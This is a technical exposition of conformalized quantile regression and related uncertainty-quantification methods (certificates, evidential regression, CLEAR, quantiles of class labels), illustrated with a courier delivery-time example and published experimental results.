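The only assumption in the proof is that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

Take the trained network as fixed. It treats the calibration examples and the new example alike, so their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. The new target falls inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most c, which happens when it ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Therefore

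P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration orders, the coverage is exactly 90%, and with 100 it is 91/101, or 90.1%. If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds but the upper one may not. Romano and colleagues give such ties as the reason one version of their method covered too much on two datasets of Facebook comments.

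The network's own training examples can't serve for calibration, because their scores would be smaller than those of new examples.

The calibration set must also be large enough for the k-th score to exist. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration examples and a 99.9% interval needs 999; with fewer, the method has to output an infinite interval.

The guaranteed probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new examples. With 99 orders in the calibration set, the true coverage of the corrected intervals varies between calibration sets around 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 5,000 orders, the standard deviation is 0.4 points. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a particle-physics application, where coverage fluctuated strongly with 50 calibration points and settled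 near the target from about 500.

CQR controls the total share of misses but not how they divide between the two ends. Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each end separately. With 99 orders, it would move the lower end down by the 95th smallest value of l(x) − y and the upper end up by the 95th smallest value of y − u(x). Each end then misses at most 5% of targets on average, but the intervals tend to be wider.

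### Coverage and width in experiments

Romano and colleagues tested 90% intervals on 11 datasets, each with 20 random splits into training and test data. The CQR models used half of the training data for calibration, while the uncorrected quantile models trained on all of it. The table gives averages, with interval widths relative to the mean absolute value of the target. A random forest is an average of many decision trees.

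| Method | Mean width | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network for the mean, fixed margin | 2.16 | 89.92 |
| Network for the mean, scaled margin | 1.81 | 89.95 |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.51 |
| Quantile network with CQR | 1.40 | 90.05 |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 2.23 | 92.62 |
| Quantile forest with CQR | 1.41 | 90.33 |

The first row uses the standard conformal method, which adds the same margin to every prediction of the mean. CQR's intervals were about a third narrower at the same coverage because they could be narrow for easy inputs and wide for hard ones. On 10 of the 11 datasets, CQR had narrower intervals than both conformal methods based on the mean.

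More surprisingly, CQR also beat the uncorrected quantile network on both measures, even though it trained on half as much data. Romano and colleagues point out that uncorrected intervals are sometimes too wide, which a negative shift can fix. Sorting crossed quantiles reduced CQR's average width from 1.40 to 1.35, while correcting each end separately increased it to 1.58.

The shortfall averages 1.5 points, but it is much larger on some datasets. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) reports results for quantile networks with and without CQR on nine datasets, five of which appear here. The target coverage is again 90%.

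| Dataset | Coverage before (%) | Coverage after (%) | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments | 88.1 | 90.1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Blog feedback | 82.9 | 89.9 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| Robot arm | 84.6 | 90.1 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Naval engines | 89.9 | 89.8 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Medical spending 19 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

On the medical data, widening the intervals by about 10% recovered 7.5 percentage points of coverage. Many of the missed targets must have been just outside the original intervals.

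### One shift for every input

CQR adds the same number of minutes to every interval. In the courier example, the uncorrected intervals covered 80% of deliveries at both distances. Extending each end by 0.7 minutes raises coverage to 93% at 2 km but only 87% at 10 km, where delays are five times as long. Average coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the correction has made coverage uneven across distances.

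*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a drug's effect with 95% intervals. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the marginal guarantee, provided that they were right often enough for older patients.

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual and keep its intervals usefully short. Suppose delivery distances vary continuously, so no two orders come from exactly the same distance. We can't rule out from the data that orders from almost exactly 7.31 km away behave differently, perhaps because they all go to an island with an unreliable ferry. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every distance, whatever the true distribution, must allow for such an exception at every distance. Barber and colleagues restate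 a proof by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman that the intervals from such a method must have infinite expected length at almost every input. Only inputs that recur with positive probability are exempt. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), others have proved similar results for intervals that should contain the conditional mean or median.

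A weaker goal is coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Very wide intervals can achieve this. If at most a share αδ of all targets fall outside their intervals, the miss rate in any such subgroup is at most αδ/δ = α, even if all the misses occur there. To guarantee 90% coverage in every subgroup with at least a tenth of the orders, the courier would use 99% intervals. For a 10 km order, the true 99% interval is 53 minutes wide, compared with 29 minutes for the 90% interval. Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no method with this guarantee can produce substantially narrower intervals on average.

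These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. If the target's distribution changes smoothly with the input, some methods have conditional coverage that approaches the desired level as the amount of data grows. A guarantee is also possible for a limited list of subgroups chosen in advance. Barber and colleagues compute a separate correction for each subgroup and give every new input the largest correction among the subgroups it belongs to. This works well if the list is simple compared with the amount of calibration data. If the subgroups can separate the data points in too many ways, the earlier limit applies again.

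### Scaled and local corrections

Making the correction proportional to the predicted uncertainty could address the courier's problem. This means dividing each CQR score by the width of its predicted interval, computing the correction from the divided scores, and multiplying it by the interval width for the new input. The intervals would then grow by 4.4% of their width at each end, which is 0.2 minutes at 2 km and 1.0 minute at 10 km. Coverage would be 90% at both distances. The marginal guarantee still holds because its proof applies to any score function defined using only the training data.

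Scaling, which predates CQR, trains one model for the mean, μ̂(x), and another for the typical size of its errors, σ̂(x), and uses the score |y − μ̂(x)|/σ̂(x). Its intervals are symmetric, so they fit a skewed target poorly. Romano and colleagues also point out that the second model learns from the first model's errors on the training data, which a large network may have reduced almost to zero. In that case, σ̂(x) is a poor estimate of the error size on new data, and the intervals adapt poorly to the input. This method produced the average width of 1.81 in their experiments.

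Scaled intervals can also be narrower than CQR's. George, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation*, compared the methods on a simplified weather model, where a network imitates a computationally intensive algorithm for combining forecasts with observations. All the methods had coverage close to 90%. For wind speed, the scaled intervals were mostly between 0.0024 and 0.0032 wide, while CQR's were between 0.0038 and 0.0050. Scaled intervals were also narrower for fluid height. For rain, which is zero at many locations, George and colleagues considered scaling too unstable, whereas CQR produced suitably lopsided intervals.

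*Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) makes the correction on the scale of probabilities. A network estimates the whole distribution function, and the method checks which predicted levels actually contain 90% of the held-out targets. For the courier, the supposed 5% quantile is really the 10% quantile, so the method would move to a more extreme level, which corrects both distances at once. The paper proves marginal coverage for any sample size, but conditional coverage only in the limit of large samples and only if the estimated distribution approaches the true one.

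If the errors follow no such simple pattern, one can calibrate different regions of the input space separately. The simplest version, Mondrian conformal prediction, divides the inputs into fixed groups and calibrates within each. This guarantees coverage for every group, but each group needs enough calibration examples, and the groups with the worst predictions are often the smallest.

Dubey and colleagues faced this problem with networks that replace slow calculations of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. In collisions that produce a Z boson and two gluons, their quantile network's 68% intervals had about the right coverage for common, low-mass events, but coverage fell below 20% for rare, high-mass events. CQR corrected the marginal coverage by narrowing all the intervals, which lowered coverage across the whole range of masses, including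 for the high-mass events, where it was already too low.

Their remedy, FALCON, adds a correction that varies with the input:

1. Choose ten regions along the mass axis and generate 100 new events in each.
2. Compute the correction that each region needs and connect the ten values with straight lines, which gives a function g(x).
3. Subtract g(x) from each score in the ordinary calibration set of 5,000 events, and compute a single shift c from the results.
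4. Output the interval from l(x) − g(x) − c to u(x) + g(x) + c.

The last shift restores the marginal coverage guarantee because the calibration events are not used to choose g. With FALCON, coverage was at most 10 percentage points above the target over most of the mass range. In the rest of the range, there were too few events to measure coverage well.

The method needs new data from the rare regions. A physicist can simulate this data, but a courier firm would have to wait to collect it. The method also corrects the intervals only along the chosen axis. When Dubey and colleagues placed regions along both mass and scattering angle, the results got worse because the quantile network already handled the angle well and the extra interpolation added noise.

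### Orthogonal quantile regression

Feldman and colleagues instead change how the network learns its quantiles. A 90% interval built from the true quantiles covers the target with probability 90% at every input, so its width doesn't help predict whether it will cover the target. A network whose wide intervals miss more often than its narrow ones must therefore have some conditional quantiles wrong.

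Their method, orthogonal quantile regression, adds a penalty for such a link to the training loss:

pinball loss + γ |corr(L, V)|.

Here L is the width of the interval, V is 1 if it contains the target and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, a smooth function replaces V so that gradients exist. With unlimited data, the true quantiles still minimise the sum, because they minimise the first term and make the second zero.

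In a simulation with 50 inputs, 80% of the examples belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority with noisier targets. The intended coverage was 90%.

| Training loss | Majority coverage (%) | Minority coverage (%) | Majority width | Minority width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | 79.6 | 66.3 | 1.59 | 6.45 |
| With the penalty | 87.2 | 82.6 | 1.62 | 9.18 |

The penalty raised majority coverage by almost 8 points while barely widening the intervals, so it seems to have reduced overfitting as well as helping the minority. Coverage was still below 90% in both groups, but one can apply CQR afterwards.

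Results on real data are mixed. After CQR, the penalty reduced the correlation between width and coverage, which it directly targets, on all nine datasets. Another test searches for the slab of input space (the region between two parallel planes) with the worst coverage and compares its coverage with the average. By this measure, the penalty helped on six datasets and hurt on three. On the naval data, it almost tripled the average interval width, from 0.55 to 1.51, and worsened coverage in the worst slab.

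Intervals can also still be wrong when their width and coverage are independent. The courier's 16.1-minute window always has the same width, so width can't predict coverage, yet the window fails far more often at 10 km than at 2 km.

### When the new data differ

If conditions change after calibration, the examples are no longer exchangeable and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the courier has perfect 90% intervals and then roadworks double the average delay. The interval for a 10 km order, from 30.5 to 60.0 minutes, now contains only 75% of deliveries. A change in the mix of orders can also reduce coverage. With CQR's fixed shift of 0.7 minutes, coverage would fall from 90% to 87% if every order came from 10 km away. Intervals with 90% coverage at each distance would keep that coverage if only the mix of distances changed.

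*Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (Simm, Hoose and Beucler, 2026) provides a realistic test of the correction. Its quantile networks estimate how fast processes such as rain formation occur inside clouds. The training and calibration data came from a weather model's output for 2022, and the test data came from its output for 2023. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals.

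| Process | Before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud droplets merge into rain | 89.7 | 89.8 |
| Raindrops collect cloud droplets | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Rain evaporates | 95.7 | 90.1 |
| Rain freezes | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Ice melts into rain | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Droplets freeze onto ice | 92.6 | 89.4 |

The correction helped most where the networks were furthest off, and the interval widths stayed similar throughout. It didn't always help. For a quantile forest that predicted the first process, coverage fell from 89.5% to 86.4%.

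Simm and colleagues suggest that sampling variation or a mild violation of exchangeability caused the 3.6-point shortfall in coverage. Each calibration set had 1.6 million points, so chance could hardly explain a shortfall that large if the points were independent. But the points came from only six simulated days, which also supplied the training data. A model trained on other points in the same clouds will probably make smaller errors there than on a new day. Similarly, *PRecover 1.0* (2026) reports that coverage after correction averaged 88.1% for one set of cloud process rates and 87.0% for another.

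Choosing the right unit for calibration can reduce this problem. Bahmani predicts stress in soft tissue as a machine stretches it. Measurements from one stretching test resemble each other, so he treats the whole test as a single example and scores it by its largest error. This widens the intervals but makes exchangeability more plausible. Grouping measurements this way can't help with stretches beyond the calibrated range, where his intervals became narrower than the true spread.

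### How much the quantile model still matters

Marginal coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model as long as the data are exchangeable. Suppose the courier's network outputs zero for both quantiles of every order. Each score is then the delivery time, and with a large calibration set CQR would give every customer the interval from −46 to 46 minutes. Average coverage would be 90%, even though the interval ignores the distance.

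Correction can also reduce differences in width between models. In Romano and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected quantile forests had intervals about 50% wider than those of quantile networks. With CQR, the widths were almost equal, at 1.41 and 1.40, although the forests' quantile levels had also been tuned. If a model's intervals are too narrow or too wide by the same amount everywhere, a single shift corrects them completely.

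Applying the same shift to every interval can't account for some inputs being harder to predict than others. When the quantile model's errors vary with the input, the coverage of the corrected intervals also varies, as it does for the high-mass collisions. A better quantile model then gives narrower intervals and more even coverage, and makes coverage less sensitive to changes in the mix of inputs.

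Holding out data for calibration leaves less for training, which can make the predicted quantiles worse. Romano and colleagues held out half of their training data and still obtained narrower intervals on average. With only a few hundred examples, it is harder to decide how much to hold out, because a small calibration set makes coverage unpredictable and a small training set makes the intervals less informative.

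## What quantile intervals miss when the model lacks knowledge

A conformal correction gives the right average coverage for inputs like those in the calibration data. It does little for inputs unlike any in the training data, where the predicted quantiles can be wrong even when the interval between them is narrow. Orthonormal certificates and evidential quantile regression add an estimate of model uncertainty with a single network. CLEAR also adds one, but it needs many models.

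### A gap in the inputs

Suppose the courier's past orders came from up to 4 km away and from 7 to 10 km, with none in between. A quantile network learns the right quantiles on both sides of the gap and will probably join them with nearly straight lines. For an order from 5.5 km away, it predicts a 90% interval of 16.8 to 33.0 minutes. But the district between 4 and 7 km away has a security gate that adds 15 minutes to every delivery, so only about 24% of delivery times there fall inside the interval. The interval is too low, but its width still captures the data uncertainty exactly, because the gate delays every delivery equally and doesn't change the spread.

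The training loss alone doesn't determine the predicted quantiles in a gap between training inputs, because it sums pinball losses only at those inputs. If a function g(x) is zero at every training input, then the predicted quantile f(x, τ) and f(x, τ) + g(x) have the same training loss, however large g is in the gap. The prediction there therefore depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser.

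Sparse data cause a milder version of the problem. The standard error of the estimated 95% quantile is about 2 minutes with 400 orders from 10 km away, but about 9 minutes with only 25. In both cases, a quantile head outputs a single number that doesn't show how many orders it is based on.

Calibration data usually have the same gaps as the training data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) simulated a regression problem with almost no data for x between 7 and 8. Standard conformal intervals stayed narrow in that gap, but their marginal coverage was still valid because new inputs rarely fall there.

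The failure matters more when a model moves to new conditions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. A quantile network covered 90% of test points drawn from the same conditions as its training data. Coverage fell to 85% when the test data were concentrated towards one end of the range, and to 46% when they came from new conditions, such as concrete older than any in the training data. Under new conditions, the network's root-mean-square error rose from 5% to 39% of the target's range, but the average width of its intervals was only 27% of that range. The coverage of CQR, here built on decision trees, fell from 96% to 56%.

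### Orthonormal certificates

In the paper that introduced SQR, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz also proposed a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. It uses functions like g, which are zero on the training data but may be far from zero elsewhere.

The method starts from a trained network and takes the features φ(x) from its last hidden layer. It then trains k linear functions of these features, called certificates, to output zero for every training example. With the certificates as the columns of a matrix C, the objective is to minimise

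(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ_c(Cᵀφ(xᵢ), 0) + λ‖CᵀC − I‖,

where ℓ_c is a loss such as the squared error and I is the identity matrix. Setting C to zero would make the first term zero but would detect nothing. The second term therefore pushes each certificate towards length one and makes the certificates perpendicular to each other. The score for a new input is

u(x) = ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖².

A user can flag any input whose score exceeds a high percentile of the scores for familiar data.

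With the squared error, the certificates find the directions in which the training features vary least. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data, would normally discard these directions. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, which average zero and are nearly equal in every training example. The certificate is then (a − b)/√2. An input with features (3, 3) scores 0 and one with features (3, 1) scores 2. But an input with features (30, 30) also scores 0, even if no training feature exceeded 5. Under Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's theorem, which assumes normally distributed features, certificates can likewise separate new data from old only if the two datasets' low-variance directions differ sufficiently.

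A linear certificate can also miss the courier's gap. If the features change linearly between 4 and 7 km, the features at 5.5 km are the average of those at the two edges, so a certificate that is close to zero at both edges is also close to zero at 5.5 km.

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested the certificates on image classifiers in 2019. They trained each network on five of a dataset's ten classes and used the certificate score to pick out images of the other five. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Softmax entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the known classes, and BALD measures disagreement between repeated passes with dropout.

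| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| BALD | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The certificates matched BALD on average with a single pass and beat entropy on three of the four datasets. But entropy did better on SVHN and needs no extra training. A conference reviewer of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's paper objected that the differences were usually within one standard deviation. The poor result for PCA suggests that the least-variance explanation is incomplete.

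These tests used classifiers, so they don't show how well certificates detect bad quantile intervals. The score also isn't in the target's units, so the courier can't tell from a score of 2 how many minutes to add. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz left combining the two uncertainties to future work.

In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure model uncertainty in regression with one network. They feed the network's first prediction back in as an extra input and measure how much the next prediction changes.

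### Evidential quantile regression

Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira (2023), in *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, train a network to output a distribution over each quantile instead of a single value. Their starting point is that minimising the pinball loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density is

(τ(1 − τ)/σ) exp(−ℓ_τ(y, μ)/σ).

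Here μ is the quantile and σ is a scale. The distribution is a computational device, and the real target need not follow it. The distribution is also a mixture of normal distributions with mean μ + az and variance bσz, where z is exponentially distributed with mean σ and the constants a and b depend only on τ.

The network doesn't know μ and σ, so it outputs the four parameters of a distribution over them:

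μ ~ Normal(γ, σ/ν), and σ ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β).

The predicted quantile is γ. The expected scale, β/(α − 1), measures data uncertainty, and the variance of μ, β/(ν(α − 1)), measures model uncertainty. The second equals the first divided by ν, so ν acts like a count of the observations that support the estimate. The network should output a small ν for an unfamiliar input.

With z fixed at its mean, averaging over μ and σ gives a Student-t distribution for the target. Its likelihood has an exact formula, so neither training nor prediction requires random sampling. The training loss also includes a penalty,

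λ ℓ_τ(y, γ)(2ν + α + 1/β),

which makes errors more costly when the network reports strong evidence.

In simulations with exponential noise, the method's average error in the 95% quantile was 3.3, compared with 4.1 for an ensemble of five networks and 14.0 for an evidential method that assumes normal noise. On nine standard datasets, its pinball loss was similar to that of ensembles and dropout, but ensembles took three to four times as long to make predictions and dropout took six to nine times as long. In networks trained to estimate depth in indoor photographs, model uncertainty rose on street scenes about as clearly as it did with the other two methods. Hüttel and colleagues consider the need to tune λ for each application one of the method's biggest drawbacks.

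### Criticism of evidential methods

A Student-t distribution has three parameters, but the network has four outputs per quantile, so many combinations of outputs fit the data equally well. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), for example, the method for normal noise that Hüttel and colleagues extended, ν and β affect the likelihood only through β(1 + ν)/ν. This expression equals 2 both for ν = 1 with β = 1 and for ν = 4 with β = 1.6, but the first pair gives 2.5 times as much model uncertainty. Both pairs give the same likelihood, so the reported uncertainty depends on the penalty and on how training proceeds.

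Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, conclude that the normal version is a heuristic and not an exact measure of uncertainty. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, examined a wider range of methods and found problems with identifiability and convergence. They argue that the resulting values are relative, so a network may rank inputs sensibly by model uncertainty even when the size of the numbers has no clear meaning.

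Another objection is that the distributions that minimise evidential losses put all their probability on a single point, which would mean no model uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs of this but still uses the approach, because regularisation and early stopping can prevent the collapse and leave a useful proxy for that uncertainty. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports errors in some of the proofs in an early critique of the approach.

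Evidential classifiers have done poorly in recent tests. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods on ImageNet, a large image dataset. Two evidential methods were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images, while ensembles clearly beat an ordinary single network. The comparison did not include the quantile version. Detection is also an imperfect test of model uncertainty. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the best strategy for detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from the usual scores for model uncertainty. This caveat also applies to the 2019 tests of certificates.

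### CLEAR: weighting the two uncertainties

CLEAR, the method that Azizi and colleagues applied to house prices in Ames, gives up the single model. Its interval runs from

f̂(x) − w₁a₋(x) − w₂e₋(x) to f̂(x) + w₁a₊(x) + w₂e₊(x),

where a stands for data uncertainty, e for model uncertainty, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. In the main version, the steps are:

1. Fit 100 models to resampled training data. Let f̂(x) be their median prediction, and let e₋ and e₊ be the distances from it to a low and a high quantile of the 100 predictions.
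2. Fit quantile models to the residuals y − f̂(x). Let a₋ and a₊ be the distances from the median residual to its low and high quantiles.
3. For each of more than 4,000 values of the ratio w₂/w₁, find the smallest w₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data.
4. Keep the ratio with the lowest pinball loss at the two ends of the interval.

The two estimates need weights because they can be on different scales. Suppose the courier's models disagree by 1 minute in each direction at 10 km and by 5 minutes in the gap, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The interval at 10 km widens slightly, to between 28.5 and 62.0 minutes. At 5.5 km it becomes 6.8 to 43.0 minutes, which contains 88% of the deliveries delayed by the gate.

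Azizi and colleagues tested 95% intervals on 17 datasets. The table shows how much worse each alternative was than CLEAR on average, with widths compared at equal coverage.

| Alternative | Extra width | Extra pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models only | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Quantiles of the target only | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| Quantiles of the residuals only | 3.0% | 9.4% |

Fitting quantiles to residuals thus accounts for most of the reduction in interval width compared with ordinary quantile regression. A quantile model that underfits the residuals at worst gives every prediction the same margin, but a model that underfits the target variable can also put the interval in the wrong place. Adding model uncertainty reduces the average width only slightly, but it changes where the intervals are wide. In simulations, intervals from residual quantiles contained the true value too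 rarely where data were sparse, while CLEAR stayed close to the target coverage throughout.

Those results mostly used decision trees. In a separate test with neural networks, CLEAR combined SQR with an ensemble and produced intervals 13% narrower than SQR alone and 29% narrower than the ensemble alone. The standard version chooses both weights on the same held-out data, so the exact conformal guarantee applies only to a modified version. Azizi and colleagues warn that the weights could overfit with fewer than about 150 calibration examples.

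### How far one network can go

A single network can output quantiles and a warning score in one pass, but converting that score into a justified number of extra minutes is much harder. CLEAR does this by measuring disagreement in minutes and scaling it with held-out data. Cabezas and colleagues compromise by keeping the original quantile network and fitting a second, Bayesian model of the conformal scores on half of the calibration data. They use the other half to set the correction. The second model is less certain where it has few examples, so the intervals widen there, and the method still guarantees marginal coverage.

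Using several models doesn't guarantee good coverage far from the training data either. Under the most severe shift in Lawal and colleagues' tests, ensembles of five networks covered only 60% of targets. Their intervals were usually wider where their errors were larger, but not by enough. ReLU networks continue in straight lines beyond the data, and their disagreement grows only if those lines diverge. Lawal and colleagues didn't test CLEAR, which could enlarge the disagreement through w₂. But CLEAR would choose that weight using familiar data, and in their tests, improvements from tuning on such data didn't carry over to the most severe shift.

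A model can also decline to give an interval. Lawal and colleagues also tested a version of CQR that gives more weight to calibration examples resembling the new input and abstains when those examples provide too little support. On the five datasets where the test inputs lay outside the training range, it abstained on 98% of points. A quantile network with certificates could abstain too, and the score's lack of units would not matter because the user would only compare it with a threshold. This would work only if the certificates detected the unfamiliar input, and they could not detect roadworks that lengthen deliveries while the distance and the hour look the same as before.

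## Quantiles when the target is a class

Many networks predict a class instead of a number, such as whether a delivery will be late. A quantile head can be trained on a yes-or-no class by coding it as 1 or 0 and using the pinball loss. The resulting quantiles are valid, but they only give information about the probability of a "yes", which an ordinary classifier outputs directly. Other methods predict quantiles of a hidden score behind the label. Labels alone don't determine those quantiles, so the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

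### The quantiles of a yes-or-no label

Let Y be 1 if a delivery is late and 0 if it is on time, and let p be the probability that it is late, given the inputs. The distribution function jumps to 1 − p at 0 and to 1 at 1, so the quantiles are

Q(τ | x) = 0 if τ ≤ 1 − p, and 1 if τ > 1 − p.

Minimising the pinball loss gives the same result. For a prediction q between 0 and 1, a late delivery costs τ(1 − q) and a punctual one costs (1 − τ)q. The expected loss is

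L(q) = pτ(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − τ)q = pτ + (1 − p − τ)q,

which is a straight line in q. It slopes upwards when τ is below 1 − p, so the best prediction is 0. It slopes downwards when τ is above 1 − p, so the best prediction is 1. At τ = 1 − p, every q between 0 and 1 is equally good.

Suppose the courier promises to deliver 10 km orders within 33.6 minutes. About 70% of them are late, so p = 0.7 and the quantile jumps from 0 to 1 at τ = 0.3. The 90% prediction interval runs from the 5% quantile, which is 0, to the 95% quantile, which is 1, so it contains both possible outcomes and is useless. The same happens whenever p lies between 0.05 and 0.95. An order with a 6% chance of being late gets the same interval as one with a 50% chance, even though the second order's outcome is far more uncertain.

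The level at which the quantile jumps from 0 to 1 determines the probability p of class 1. The quantile equals 1 for a share p of all levels, so its average over τ is p. We can therefore recover the probability by averaging an SQR network's outputs over many levels.

Training at all levels is also equivalent to minimising the Brier score, the squared error (p̂ − y)² between the probability and the label. If the predicted quantile jumps at 1 − p̂, the pinball loss averaged over τ is (1 − p̂)²/2 for a late delivery and p̂²/2 for a punctual one, which is half the Brier score in both cases. A network with a single output can minimise that score without taking τ as an input.

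Knowing p is enough to describe the data uncertainty fully, because p determines the whole distribution of a 0/1 label. A range for p, such as "between 0.6 and 0.8", describes model uncertainty, and quantiles of the label can't provide it.

### Ordered and unordered classes

Quantiles can describe more when the target has several classes in a natural order. If a parcel has a 70% chance of being on time, a 20% chance of being one day late and a 10% chance of being two days late, the quantile is "on time" up to τ = 0.7, "one day late" up to 0.9, and "two days late" above that. The jumps at 0.7 and 0.9 determine all three probabilities.

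The intervals are also more useful, though coarse. The 80% interval, between the levels 0.1 and 0.9, runs from "on time" to "one day late" and covers 90% of such parcels. The 90% interval covers all of them.

Changing the numbers that stand for the classes doesn't change which class is at each quantile, as long as the order stays the same. If we recode "two days late" from 2 to 10, the 95% quantile is still the last class, but the mean rises from 0.4 to 1.2. The training loss does depend on the numbers, because confusing two classes adds more to the loss when their numbers are further apart.

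Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz describe this extension of SQR to ordered classes and test it with two. Their data covered 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish, whose age one can read from the number of rings in the shell. The network had to predict from physical measurements whether an abalone had more than ten rings. They compared the pinball loss with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. Both losses used the same architecture and settings, with 30 runs each:

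| Measure | Pinball loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| AUC | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |

The AUC measures how well the scores separate old abalone from young ones. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz conclude that the results are within the margin of those from cross-entropy. But if the ± figures are standard deviations across the 30 runs, the standard error of the difference is less than 0.01, so the 0.03 gap in AUC is probably real. Training with a loss at a single quantile level could cause such a gap, because the network's ideal output is then 0 or 1. All the animals on the same side of the threshold would be tied, whereas cross-entropy rewards the network for ranking them.

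Classes without an order have no quantiles. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.4, a dog with probability 0.3 and a ship with probability 0.3. If we number the classes in the order cat, dog, ship, the median is "dog". In the order dog, cat, ship it is "cat", and in the order cat, ship, dog it is "ship".

A conference reviewer of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's paper raised this problem. The paper had suggested building one SQR model on each logit, the raw score that a classifier computes for a class. The reviewer asked what this meant, criticised the lack of systematic classification experiments, and thought SQR suited only regression and possibly ordered classes. The authors' reply included new experiments, and the reviewer then considered the concerns adequately addressed. One can train a separate yes-or-no model for each class, but each model again yields only a probability.

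### A hidden score behind the label

Economists have long used another approach, in which the label records whether an unobserved number, Y*, reaches a threshold. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (Volgushev, 2013) gives examples such as the decision to retire or to make a major purchase. In these examples, Y* summarises a person's preferences, and the label is 1 if Y* is at least zero. For the courier, Y* could be how many minutes late a delivery is.

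Charles Manski introduced a version of this model in 1975 that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. The hidden score is a linear function of the inputs plus noise whose median is zero, so the linear function is the median of the score. In 1985 he extended the model to any quantile level. The quantiles of the label follow from those of the score:

Q_τ(Y | x) = 1 if Q_τ(Y* | x) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

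For example, the 90% quantile of lateness for the courier's 10 km orders is 53.0 − 33.6 = 19.4 minutes. This is positive, so the 90% quantile of the label is 1.

Manski's maximum score estimator chooses the function f that maximises

Σᵢ [yᵢ − (1 − τ)] × 1{f(xᵢ) ≥ 0}.

At τ = 0.9, predicting that an order will be late adds 0.9 to the total if it is late and subtracts 0.1 if it is not. The prediction raises the total on average when p, the probability that the order is late, exceeds 1 − τ = 0.1. Maximising the total is equivalent to minimising the pinball loss for the prediction 1{f(x) ≥ 0}.

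The step from 0 to 1 makes the estimator hard to use. A small change in f usually leaves every prediction the same, so there is no gradient to follow. The error also shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Joel Horowitz in 1992 and Gregory Kordas in 2006 replaced the step with a smooth curve. This speeds up convergence, but the objective can still have several local maxima.

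### What the labels reveal

Volgushev explains what one can learn about the hidden score from labels. If its distribution is continuous around zero, then

- p > 1 − τ when the τ-quantile of the score is positive,
- p = 1 − τ when it is zero, and
- p < 1 − τ when it is negative.

Labels can therefore reveal the sign of the quantile at each input but not its size, because doubling every hidden score would leave all the labels unchanged.

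For the median, *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) also proves the converse. If p is never exactly 0, ½ or 1, and a linear function has the same sign as p − ½ at every input, then some hidden score with that function as its median could have produced the labels. The data can therefore contradict the model only if no linear function matches the sign of p − ½ at every input.

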